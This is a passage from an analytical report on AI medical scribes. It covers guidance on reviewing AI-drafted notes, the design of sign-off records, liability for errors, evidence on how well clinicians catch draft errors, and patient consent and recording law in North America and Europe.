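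The documents also don't specify what evidence of a review should remain, so a clinic may be unable to show that one took place. They say little about adapting reviews when a product changes. A testing centre in South West England found errors in the summaries of every product it tried, and accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned that a scribe handles doses well could therefore be wrong after an update.

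Atiku coded the documents alone, and a second pass removed 344 of the 714 initial codings, so the quoted passages are better evidence than any count based on the coding. The search also excluded professional associations such as the British Medical Association, whose advice to members may be more specific. The study covers the documents' requirements and did not examine whether clinics follow them.

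The duty to review does not seem to be enough in practice. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports an August 2026 warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, that patients are often the ones who notice errors. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, after the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Comparing the note with the result could have revealed the error.

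### Ontario's technical controls

According to Atiku, January 2026 guidance from Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner requires someone to check AI-generated information for accuracy before it enters the record. Because an AI scribe might save text before that happens, the guidance also calls for software that flags unreviewed content and blocks its disclosure until someone has verified it.

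Most other guidance states a duty to review notes but sets no requirements for the software. The CMPA, which gives Canadian doctors legal protection, advises them to review scribe notes to keep incorrect information out of the record. *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, from British Columbia's privacy regulator (OIPC BC), makes human review mandatory before clinical use. *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026), from the Canadian law firm BLG, adds that British Columbia expects staff training and periodic audits, and that Alberta wants reviewers to look for errors such as one patient's session getting mixed with another's. A duty alone doesn't stop a note from reaching a pharmacy if the clinician forgets to review it, whereas Ontario's controls keep the note flagged and prevent it from being sent.

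Baker McKenzie's *Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026) explains that the guidance creates no obligations for the private sector, and Torkin Manes' *Responsible use of AI scribes in the health care sector* notes that the accompanying checklist is not legally binding. Still, the guidance shows what the regulator that enforces Ontario's health privacy law considers good practice.

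A more basic weakness of the controls is that the flag probably disappears when somebody clicks "reviewed". They work well for forgotten drafts but do little about hurried reviews, so the guidance relies on people to prevent those. Baker McKenzie reports that the guidance calls for trained, well-resourced and independent reviewers, and for protection against reprisals when staff report errors. The firm points out that this could be costly for organisations that adopted AI to save work.

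### What a sign-off record should contain

A sign-off record would collect in one place what a particular signature covered. The audit log may already hold most of the pieces, but an investigator has to assemble them. For the example report, it could look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version shown | Hash of the text on screen at signing, with the text itself in storage |
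| Sources opened | Creatinine result, medication list; transcript not opened |
| Changes made | Apixaban 2.5 mg changed to 5 mg |
| Values confirmed singly | Dose and creatinine confirmed; allergies not confirmed |
| Signer | Name and role |
| Meaning | "Reviewed and accepted, except as marked" |
| Time of signing | 14:32, separate from the time of the visit |
| Later amendments | Two days later, same clinician: "allergies not discussed"; original line still legible |

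The software should calculate the hash from the text on the clinician's screen. If it uses the text in the database instead, a mix-up like the one in London would produce a record that looks correct but contains the wrong version. The software should refuse to complete the signature if the two texts differ.

Confirming values one at a time means the clinician takes a separate action for each high-risk fact. TMLT's *Using AI medical scribes*, advice from a Texas malpractice insurer, suggests prompts for medications, doses and allergies. The list should stay short, because clinicians will click through 50 prompts without reading them. Each prompt also needs a "not confirmed" option, which is more useful to a pharmacist than a signature on a value nobody checked. Without that option, a busy clinician who can't remember discussing allergies must either reopen the transcript or make a false statement.

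Amendments have to keep the original text. TMLT quotes a Texas rule that requires a correction to identify its author and date and leave the earlier text legible. If the clinician overwrote "no known drug allergies", the record would no longer show the entry a pharmacist had relied on.

None of these fields shows how closely the clinician read. Testing that takes experiments with known errors.

### Batches, trainees and drafts nobody signs

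Suppose a clinician finishes the day with 20 unsigned notes and presses "sign all". At the average of 29 sentences per note in the study by Asgari and colleagues, the notes would contain 580 sentences, and reading them in four minutes would leave about 0.4 seconds for each. UTHealth Houston gives a similar example of inappropriate use, in which a provider signs several AI notes without reading them and some contain physical examinations that never happened.

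The law mostly regulates the form of such signatures. *28 Pa. Code § 563.13*, a Pennsylvania rule for surgical facilities, requires a separate authentication for each entry and does not accept one signature for a whole record. Part 11 lets people who sign several records in one session use reduced credentials after the first, but each record still needs its own signature. Software could satisfy both rules by applying 20 signatures in a second. Batch signing is harmless if the clinician reviewed each note after its visit and left only the signature for later. A sensible system would therefore include a note in a batch only if the signer had opened its current version, and would ask for the single-value confirmations first.

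When a trainee and a supervisor both sign a note, each may assume that the other checked it. The trainee was in the room and can say whether anyone asked about allergies, but the supervisor may have seen the patient briefly or not at all, and can only judge whether the plan makes sense. Where state law or hospital policy requires a countersignature, CMS expects the medical staff's rules to set out the process. Those rules should give the signatures different meanings, such as "accurate account of the visit" for the trainee and "plan reviewed and agreed" for the supervisor. If the supervisor edits the history, the trainee should see the change, because the note no longer matches what the trainee attested to.

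An unsigned draft is harder to handle because somebody may need it. Suppose the patient from the example visit arrives in an emergency department that night with a bleed, and the clinic's unreviewed note is the only document with an apixaban dose. A strict block would hide the note, while showing it without a flag would make the 2.5 mg dose look confirmed. It is probably best to stop automatic transmission but let a clinician override the block in an emergency and see the text under a clear warning that nobody has checked it. The emergency doctor can then check the dose with the family or the pharmacy. Inside the clinic, Ontario's disclosure block may not help, because the province's privacy law generally treats sharing with an organisation's own staff as use, not disclosure, so colleagues there would depend on the flag.

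BLG's advice allows for review "before or soon after" a note enters the record, but this problem arises when the review comes after. A clinic that reviews notes after they enter the record should set a deadline in hours and send overdue drafts to a named person. Depending on how HIPAA classifies the draft, the patient may also have a right to see it.

Treating AI output as a draft for a clinician to sign works least well for a chart summary that software generates whenever someone opens the record, because nobody signs the summary and its wording may change by the next day. Its only reviewer is the reader, who is usually looking for a quick answer. A reader who relies on the summary's apixaban dose without opening the prescription is in effect prescribing from an unsigned note. Such a summary is best treated like a page of search results, as a way to find signed entries rather than as an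 entry itself. Each statement should link to its source, the system should log the version it displayed, and anyone who saves the text or pastes it into a note should have to sign for it.

### Who answers for an error

According to TMLT, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, holds physicians fully responsible for their documentation however they produced it, and discourages automatic signatures. The Medical Council of New Zealand says a doctor's registration cannot transfer to an AI system.

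There are good reasons to hold clinicians responsible for the AI-drafted notes they sign. The clinician was at the visit and may be the only person who knows that a suggestion to "go down to 2.5" ended in a decision to "stay on 5". Clinicians have long been responsible for notes that they dictated and someone else typed. If signers could disown what the software wrote, the next clinician would have no reason to trust a signature, and a hurried signer would have less reason to check the draft.

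The clinician who signs the report usually doesn't choose the product, write the prompt or decide how many patients to see in a morning. Atiku warns that when review is rushed or unsupported, the fiction that the tool only drafts concentrates liability on the clinician, after the organisation and vendor have already made the draft routine. An NHS employee made a similar point about the London case, telling Nolan that human errors are "fairly inevitable" if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Calling the case a one-off human error blames a distracted member of staff and doesn't explain why the tool described a patient with tonsillitis as having diabetes and a heart condition.

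The employer remains responsible after a clinician signs. British Columbia's regulator holds organisations responsible for the accuracy of what enters their records. BLG reports that in all three provinces it covered, clinicians are legally responsible for the record, but organisations stay accountable for their vendors. Employers are also generally liable under American and English law for their employees' negligence at work, so a patient harmed by the wrong apixaban dose may well be able to claim against the clinic as well as the clinician.

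Vendors are the hardest to hold liable. A contract may make the customer responsible for all checking, and Ontario's guidance advises health organisations to be wary of a vendor that disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since health care usually is one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims easier by treating software as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient would still have to show that the scribe was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult without the draft and the prompt. A vendor can also argue, with some justification, that it sold a drafting tool on the understanding that a clinician would read the drafts.

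The fairest way to divide responsibility for an error is by what each party could have prevented. A clinician who had the time and sources to catch an incorrect 2.5 mg dose but still signed the note should be held responsible for it. If the schedule left only 12 seconds per draft, the employer should share that responsibility. If a prompt update made the scribe write "no known drug allergies" in 400 notes where nobody had asked about allergies, disciplining everyone who signed them would not fix the prompt, and whoever changed it without testing it is mainly responsible.

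## How well clinicians catch errors in the drafts they sign

A clinician can fairly be held responsible for a wrong dose only if a proper review could have caught it. The usual reassurance about AI scribes, as Fox and colleagues describe it, is that a clinician signs every note. This safeguard catches an error only if the clinician reads the draft, has something to check it against, has enough time, can notice the error, and corrects it.

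### Whether the clinician reads the draft

In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. The vendor could supply individual figures for only 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in those notes and left 143 of them (14.9%) unchanged.

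Editing statistics can't distinguish a good draft that the physician read closely from a draft that nobody read, since both can be signed unedited. The example report would count as unedited whether it correctly gave the apixaban dose as 5 mg and a careful physician changed nothing, or wrongly gave 2.5 mg and the physician signed it unread.

Heavy editing doesn't prove that a draft was bad. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists rated 26 drafts for safety and gave each a perfect score. Yet in the 21 of their notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, probably to adapt the text to their specialty. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinicians who rewrite drafts to suit specialty norms, particularly when they face close scrutiny over billing or legal liability, and others who use only the sections they consider reliable.

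### What the clinician checks it against

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 speech-recognition notes that doctors at two US health organisations had dictated in 2016. Professional transcriptionists edited the notes before the doctors reviewed them. The share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, a widely repeated figure. A review of voice technology by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), *For the record*, credits human review with this drop but doesn't mention the transcriptionists.

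| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of affected notes fell by 121, with 106 of that drop coming at the transcriptionist stage and 15 at the doctors' review. The doctors still roughly halved the number of affected notes that reached them, which is a real benefit but much smaller than the headline figure.

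Transcriptionists normally edit with the recording playing, while a doctor reviewing a dictated note often relies on memory. In this study, doctors signed notes a median of more than 23 hours after the notes were returned. In one case, both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed that "PRN", meaning "as needed", had been dropped from an oxycodone prescription, so the signed note listed the opioid as taken every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

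These results are now mostly of historical interest. The 2016 software only transcribed one speaker's words, whereas an ambient scribe selects and rewrites material from a conversation, usually with no transcriptionist checking the draft before it reaches the clinician.

Radiology offers better evidence in favour of review, perhaps because radiologists have the scan open beside the draft. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital system as they reported 11,980 radiographs from AI drafts. Reports took an average of 160 seconds, compared with 189 seconds for earlier reports written without AI. Other radiologists, who didn't know which reports had started as AI drafts, reviewed 400 of each kind and found no difference in clinical accuracy. After signing, radiologists added corrections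 to 17 AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

The radiologists edited the drafts, with word changes amounting to a median of 31% of the draft's length for chest radiographs and 63% for other types. The comparison shows that reports stayed about as accurate as before, but not what share of draft errors the radiologists caught.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. Three readers reported 20 chest CT scans, sometimes from a standard template and sometimes from a simulated AI draft, and half the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the drafts. Final reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template (about eleven in 29 reports) and 0.27 with the drafts (about eight in 30), so the study was far too small to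 rule out harm or benefit. Four of its seven authors work for a company that sells radiology AI.

A larger study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, found that junior radiologists' reports averaged 4.36 for quality when they used AI drafts, compared with 4.12 for reports that other juniors wrote unaided. An earlier version of the paper, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), gives average writing times of 119 seconds with AI drafts and 147 seconds without. A senior radiologist then revised every report before release, a second check that few visit notes get.

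A clinician checking a visit note without a recording or transcript has to rely largely on memory, which fades with time. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after. By then, the clinician in the example visit might still remember deciding to keep the patient on 5 mg, but not whether anyone had asked about allergies.

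### Whether the clinician can notice the error

The most direct test of this premise used replies to patients' messages instead of visit notes. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

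- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each error in four faulty AI drafts was missed by at least 13 of 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, and that only five of the 20 flagged the ketoacidosis error. In a survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

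These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft and still miss its error. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four edited it without correcting the error.

The 66.6% may not apply directly to visit notes. The messages were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of a visit that might contradict the draft, and a mistake could not hurt anyone. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. Clinicians also seem to behave differently with real messages. In live pilots, they used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

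Still, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can be strong even when the evidence is on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

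Readers may be particularly vulnerable when an AI wrongly finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), describing what appears to be the same experiment, says that readers coped fairly well with false alarms. Omissions in visit notes could be similarly hard to catch, because a draft that leaves out the patient's ibuprofen has no entry for the clinician to question.

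*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that found much less harm. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. The pathologists may also have been wrong in some of the other 108, but the result is still far from the large drop in accuracy among the mammogram readers. The two experiments differed in task, error rate and design, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

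Trust may also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists using software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or become complacent. Like editing rates, agreement rates don't show whether the clinician checked the AI's work.

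Clinicians notice some omissions in scribe drafts. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared drafts with final notes for 248 visits to a Melbourne emergency department. The doctors added 18,140 words to drafts totalling about 44,600 words and deleted 2,274, with a median of 50 words added and none deleted per note. Of the 872 separate additions, 722 (83%) concerned information that was already in the transcript, so the doctors were mostly restoring or expanding on details that the scribe had transcribed but left out of the draft.

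The study didn't count the omitted details that the doctors failed to restore. The doctors also made few deletions, which could mean either that the drafts contained few invented details or that the doctors overlooked them.

In a scribe vendor's evaluation of its own product, cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The vendor deliberately chose two methods of different sensitivity, so some of the gap may reflect a stricter standard or false alarms, but some of it probably came from errors that the clinicians missed.

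### Whether the clinician has time

AI scribes save typing, but it is less clear that they save reviewing time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) compared AI-assisted notes with conventional notes by the same clinicians in 14 emergency departments in one US health system. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, but the median difference in active editing time was only about ten seconds (0.17 minutes) and could easily have been due to chance.

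The study measured editing time from when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in a completed draft, excluding periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. A clinician could spend two minutes reading a draft and comparing it with the chart before touching it, and none of that time would count. The study therefore provides good evidence about editing but little evidence about reading.

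The Melbourne team included reading time in its estimate of time saved, but calculated it from a typical adult reading speed of 238 words a minute. This allows about 45 seconds per draft, which leaves no time to open the medication list or replay a recording. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Over 20 visits a day, that would be an hour and a half of editing, compared with 15 minutes of reading under the Melbourne estimate.

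Time pressure could make the errors that clinicians miss more serious. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), they changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. These experts formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, whereas a clinician who starts from a finished draft may not.

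### Whether the clinician corrects it

When clinicians edit AI drafts, they often change clinical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 713 edited passages in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Each passage could count in several categories:

| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
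| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Plain language or medical jargon | 7.2% |

One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving an epilepsy drug a usable dose. This is good evidence that review can improve a note's substance. But the team sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages don't measure how often clinicians left an error in place.

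A reviewer can also make a draft worse. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that radiologists were more accurate when AI had filled in a structured report for them, but the AI alone was even more accurate, so the radiologists must have rejected some correct suggestions. In the example report, a clinician who remembered only the usual apixaban dose could change a properly reduced 2.5 mg to 5 mg and raise the patient's risk of bleeding.

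### What this could mean for 1,000 notes

If a clinic produced 1,000 drafts, 313 would contain at least one error at the 31.3% rate in the census of three scribes, or 248 if invented identities and dates were excluded. The UC Davis physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts they rated had an error with potential for serious harm, which would be 53 of the 1,000. The table shows how many faulty notes would remain after sign-off at different catch rates.

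| Share of faulty notes fixed | Basis | Of 313 | Of 248 | Of 53 serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nobody reads the drafts | 313 | 248 | 53 |
| 33.4% | Physicians in Biro's message study | 208 | 165 | 35 |
| 46.9% | Doctors in the dictation study | 166 | 132 | 28 |
| 90% | Optimistic guess | 31 | 25 | 5 |

The calculation assumes that the clinic's visits resemble those in the studies, that review either fixes every error in a note or leaves it faulty, and that reviewers introduce no new errors. It also assumes that catch rates from messages and dictated notes apply to scribe drafts, which nobody has shown. The starting figure of 53 is probably too low, because it includes only errors that the physicians noticed when asked to look.

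The all-or-nothing assumption overstates how many notes the reviewer fully corrects. The census found about 265 distinct errors in 177 faulty notes, or 1.5 per note. If half the faulty notes had one error, half had two, and the clinician had a 33.4% chance of catching each error, 243 of the 313 notes would still contain an error, compared with 208 under the all-or-nothing assumption.

A clinician who fixes 90% of the faulty notes they read, but signs 15% of all notes unread, would leave about 74 faulty notes, compared with 31 if they read every note. At that level of skill, reading every note would help more than getting better at catching errors.

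### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Protected review time is the most obvious remedy. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, argues that practices should reserve some of the time saved by scribes for checking the scribes' notes. Bala, an analyst at a medical billing company, reports no trial of the idea, and nobody appears to have published one, though the pathology experiment gives it some indirect support. Extra time may not improve checking by itself, but a clinic can't reasonably require clinicians to check notes without giving them time to do it.

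Related experiments cast doubt on whether highlighting risky or uncertain values would help clinicians catch errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations of the predictions raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a later experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms after researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists also read the scans with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. According to the headline of AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, AI can make its errors more persuasive.

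Neither experiment tested highlighted doses in a visit note. The design of the highlighting would probably matter, because if software marks only the values to which the model assigns low confidence, a high-confidence mistake stays unmarked and may look safer than before. Marking every dose and allergy statement avoids that problem, particularly if each mark opens the source. The source links tested by Kambhamettu and colleagues helped lay readers find errors, which makes links more promising than colour alone. Neither links nor colour can mark a fact that is missing from the note.

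A clinic could measure how many errors its clinicians catch by planting test errors in drafts. Researchers have done this in experiments, but there seems to be no published study of it as a routine check on AI-drafted notes. A planted error, such as a wrong dose, could end up in a real patient's record, so it would be safer to use invented patients in a separate test system and give clinicians a recording or transcript to check the drafts against.

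Small tests would be a poor way to judge individuals. If a clinician caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Pooling results across a clinic would give a more useful estimate, and repeating the test after a schedule change could show whether protected time had helped.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but may miss others. In one example from *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed the same AI-generated report. Two changed the reported position of a catheter tip, each to a different place, and the third changed nothing. One example can't show how often reviewers disagree, but it is a reason not to treat a second reviewer's edits as final.

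Sampling also limits how many patients a second review protects. If 208 of 1,000 signed notes were faulty, a perfect reviewer who checked a random 50 would find about ten of them and leave about 198 in the record. A sample can help the clinic estimate the error rate and find patterns, such as a template that repeatedly inserts false allergy statements, but the clinic would then have to search for the other affected notes.

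Software can check every finished report, at least in radiology. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that compared 25,104 radiographs with their finished reports. Clinically relevant missed findings were confirmed in 0.1% of cases, or about 25 radiographs. Because the AI works after the radiologist has finished, it can't bias the first reading. Fox and colleagues found that ordinary AI judges are close to chance at detecting omissions, so visit notes are harder to check this way.

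Edit rates are easy to monitor because the software already has the drafts and the signed notes. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. A clinic would first need to know how much its own staff normally edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classed 84.5% of 207 clinicians as moderate editors and 13.5% as high-intensity editors, who probably restructured whole drafts.

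Clinicians could game a minimum edit rate as easily as a minimum review time. A sudden change in how often a clinician edits drafts is more informative. If a clinician's share of unedited notes jumps from 5% to 40% in a month, the clinic should compare some of those notes with their recordings before drawing any conclusion, because the clinician may have stopped reading the drafts or the vendor may have improved them.

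## Patient notice and consent

Whether a clinician has a recording to check a draft against may depend on what the patient agreed to. Suppose the clinician in the example visit asks, "I use an AI tool to help with my notes, is that all right?", and the patient says yes. The patient now knows that AI is involved, but not that the tool records the conversation, that the audio goes to an outside company, or that the company may use it to improve its product. People use "consent" for all of the following:

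| What the patient gets or gives | Where the requirement comes from | What refusal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is used | State disclosure laws, GDPR transparency rules, health-system guidance | Nothing, unless the rule adds an opt-out |
| Permission to record | Recording laws, some professional and privacy guidance | The scribe stays off and the clinician writes the note |
| Permission to process health data | Usually not needed for care under HIPAA or the GDPR | Little, since the clinician must still keep a record |
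| Permission for secondary use, such as training a model | HIPAA authorization or a separate GDPR basis, with exceptions | The scribe still drafts the note, but the vendor can't use the data for itself |

### Why HIPAA allows what a state may forbid

Under HIPAA, clinics need no written authorization to use or disclose patient data for treatment, payment or health care operations, which include drafting a visit note. Paubox's *Does an AI clinical scribe need to announce that it is recording* explains that this permission also covers a scribe vendor that has signed a business associate agreement and complies with it. The original privacy rule of 2000 would have required providers to get consent first. HHS dropped that requirement in 2002, partly because pharmacists could not have filled a new patient's phoned-in prescription until the patient came in to sign a form.

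Federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one party agrees, and the clinician is a party. New York generally follows the same rule, according to CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025). But more than a dozen states require every party to agree, according to the law firm McDermott, and California is one of them. HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force, so a recording can comply with HIPAA and still be illegal.

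"Every party" includes interpreters and relatives who attend the visit. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that in semi-private rooms, the scribe may record the patient in the next bed. For a video visit between a clinician in New York and a patient in California, the clinic would be wise to follow California's rule.

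The vendor's role is also a problem because plaintiffs in California describe AI vendors as outside eavesdroppers. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes two early rulings on tools that analyse phone calls. In November 2025, a federal court in California let a claim against the vendor Invoca proceed because the company allegedly could and did use the calls for its own purposes. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over calls to dental clinics. The court found that an exception in the federal Wiretap Act applied because transcribing and analysing calls was part of the service the phone company sold.

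Neither case involved an exam room, and neither ruling was a final judgment on the facts. Still, the California court's reasoning links permission to record with secondary use of the recordings. A vendor that can train its models on recordings is easier to portray as an eavesdropper than one that can use them only to produce a draft for the clinic.

Under HIPAA, a vendor generally needs the patient's authorization to use identifiable data for its own product development. It can avoid this by removing the identifying details first, if its contract with the clinic allows that. Audio is harder to de-identify than text because HIPAA's list of identifiers includes voice prints.

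Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports on a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent claims that the vendor Abridge used recordings to improve its products without proper consent, and that nobody said the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ohio requires only one party's consent to record, so the training claim may matter more there than it would in California.

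### The legal basis in Europe

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process any personal data, and an exception to the prohibition in Article 9 to process health data. Consent can satisfy both articles, but providers usually rely on other grounds. Under Article 6, a public hospital can often cite its public task, and a private clinic can often cite its contract with the patient or its legitimate interests. Article 9(2)(h) permits processing necessary for diagnosis, care or the management of health services, provided it is done under a duty of professional secrecy.

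Consent is a poor basis for keeping clinical records because it must be freely given, and a patient who needs treatment may not feel free to refuse. Patients can also withdraw consent at any time, but a hospital has to keep a record of the care it gave.

Clinicians can write notes without a scribe, so it is debatable whether one is "necessary". The word does not mean "indispensable" here, but the provider should be able to explain why recording the whole conversation is a proportionate way to produce a note.

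The provider must still tell the patient what it does with the data, who receives it and how long it will keep it. If the provider relies on public task or legitimate interests, the patient can object under Article 21, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It would struggle to show such grounds for a scribe, because the clinician could type instead. The patient does not have this right to object if the provider relies on its contract with them, so two clinics using the same scribe may have to give their patients different choices. The legal basis also affects the patient's right to erasure.

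National law can add a separate requirement. Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority, even if the recording has a legal basis under the GDPR. A German practice may therefore need the patient's agreement to record the visit, even if it doesn't need agreement to keep the note.

Article 9(2)(h) covers the use of data for care, so a vendor that wants to train its own model on identifiable recordings needs another exception. Explicit consent is the most obvious one, and a patient's refusal should not affect the visit.

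### Posters, signatures and spoken agreement

In Atiku's comparison, official guidance on AI scribes ranges from notices to signed consent forms. Australia's Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care accepts waiting-room posters, registration forms and booking information as ways to notify patients. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner tells organisations to have a protocol for obtaining and documenting express written consent. The Medical Council of New Zealand requires informed consent when AI records a consultation, and Alberta's medical regulator advises against relying on implied consent.

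Posters, signed forms and conversations leave different evidence of consent. A poster shows what the clinic displayed, but not whether a patient read it or was able to. Several Australian states make it an offence to record a private conversation without every party's agreement, so a clinic with only a poster might have to argue that patients agreed by staying. A signature is better evidence of a decision, although people sign forms at reception without reading them. A conversation lets the patient ask questions, but leaves no evidence unless someone documents it.

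Ontario's privacy commissioner says patients who refuse an AI scribe should receive the "same or similar level of care". Saskatchewan's checklist includes whether staff are available to take notes manually, but Atiku found that few documents specify who will write the note or whether appointment times will change. If a clinic has shortened its appointments because the scribe saves typing, a patient who refuses may get less of the clinician's attention. The clinic needs spare time in its schedule for refusal to be a real option.

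### State disclosure laws

Rhode Island has the first state law aimed specifically at ambient scribes, according to JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws*. Providers must tell patients when they use a scribe, offer an opt-out and review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy. The law took effect on 16 June 2026 (Data Protection Report, *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law*, 2026). Rhode Island otherwise requires only one party's consent to a recording, so the opt-out gives patients a choice they did not have before.

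California's AI disclosure law for health care, AB 3030, has applied since January 2025. It requires AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Most of what AI scribes write, such as visit notes for the chart, falls outside the law, but a follow-up letter to the patient is covered. The letter needs no disclaimer if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it, so the clinic may later have to prove that the review took place.

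Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and to review the records the AI creates. The state's HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure of AI used in relation to a health care service or treatment, normally no later than the day the service begins. An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably falls under HB 149, while one that also suggests a diagnosis could fall under both. Neither law gives patients a right to refuse the scribe.

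### What patients agree to when they know more

Some patients who agree to an ambient scribe after a brief notice might refuse if they knew more. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had already experienced an ambient scribe. Given a brief explanation, 84 (81.6%) agreed to its use, compared with 57 (55.3%) when given details of the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement.

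Separately, 61 of the patients said they did not want the vendor to have their data. Since 84 had agreed to the tool after the brief explanation, at least 42 must have accepted it while objecting to the vendor having their data, even though the tool normally sends audio to its vendor.

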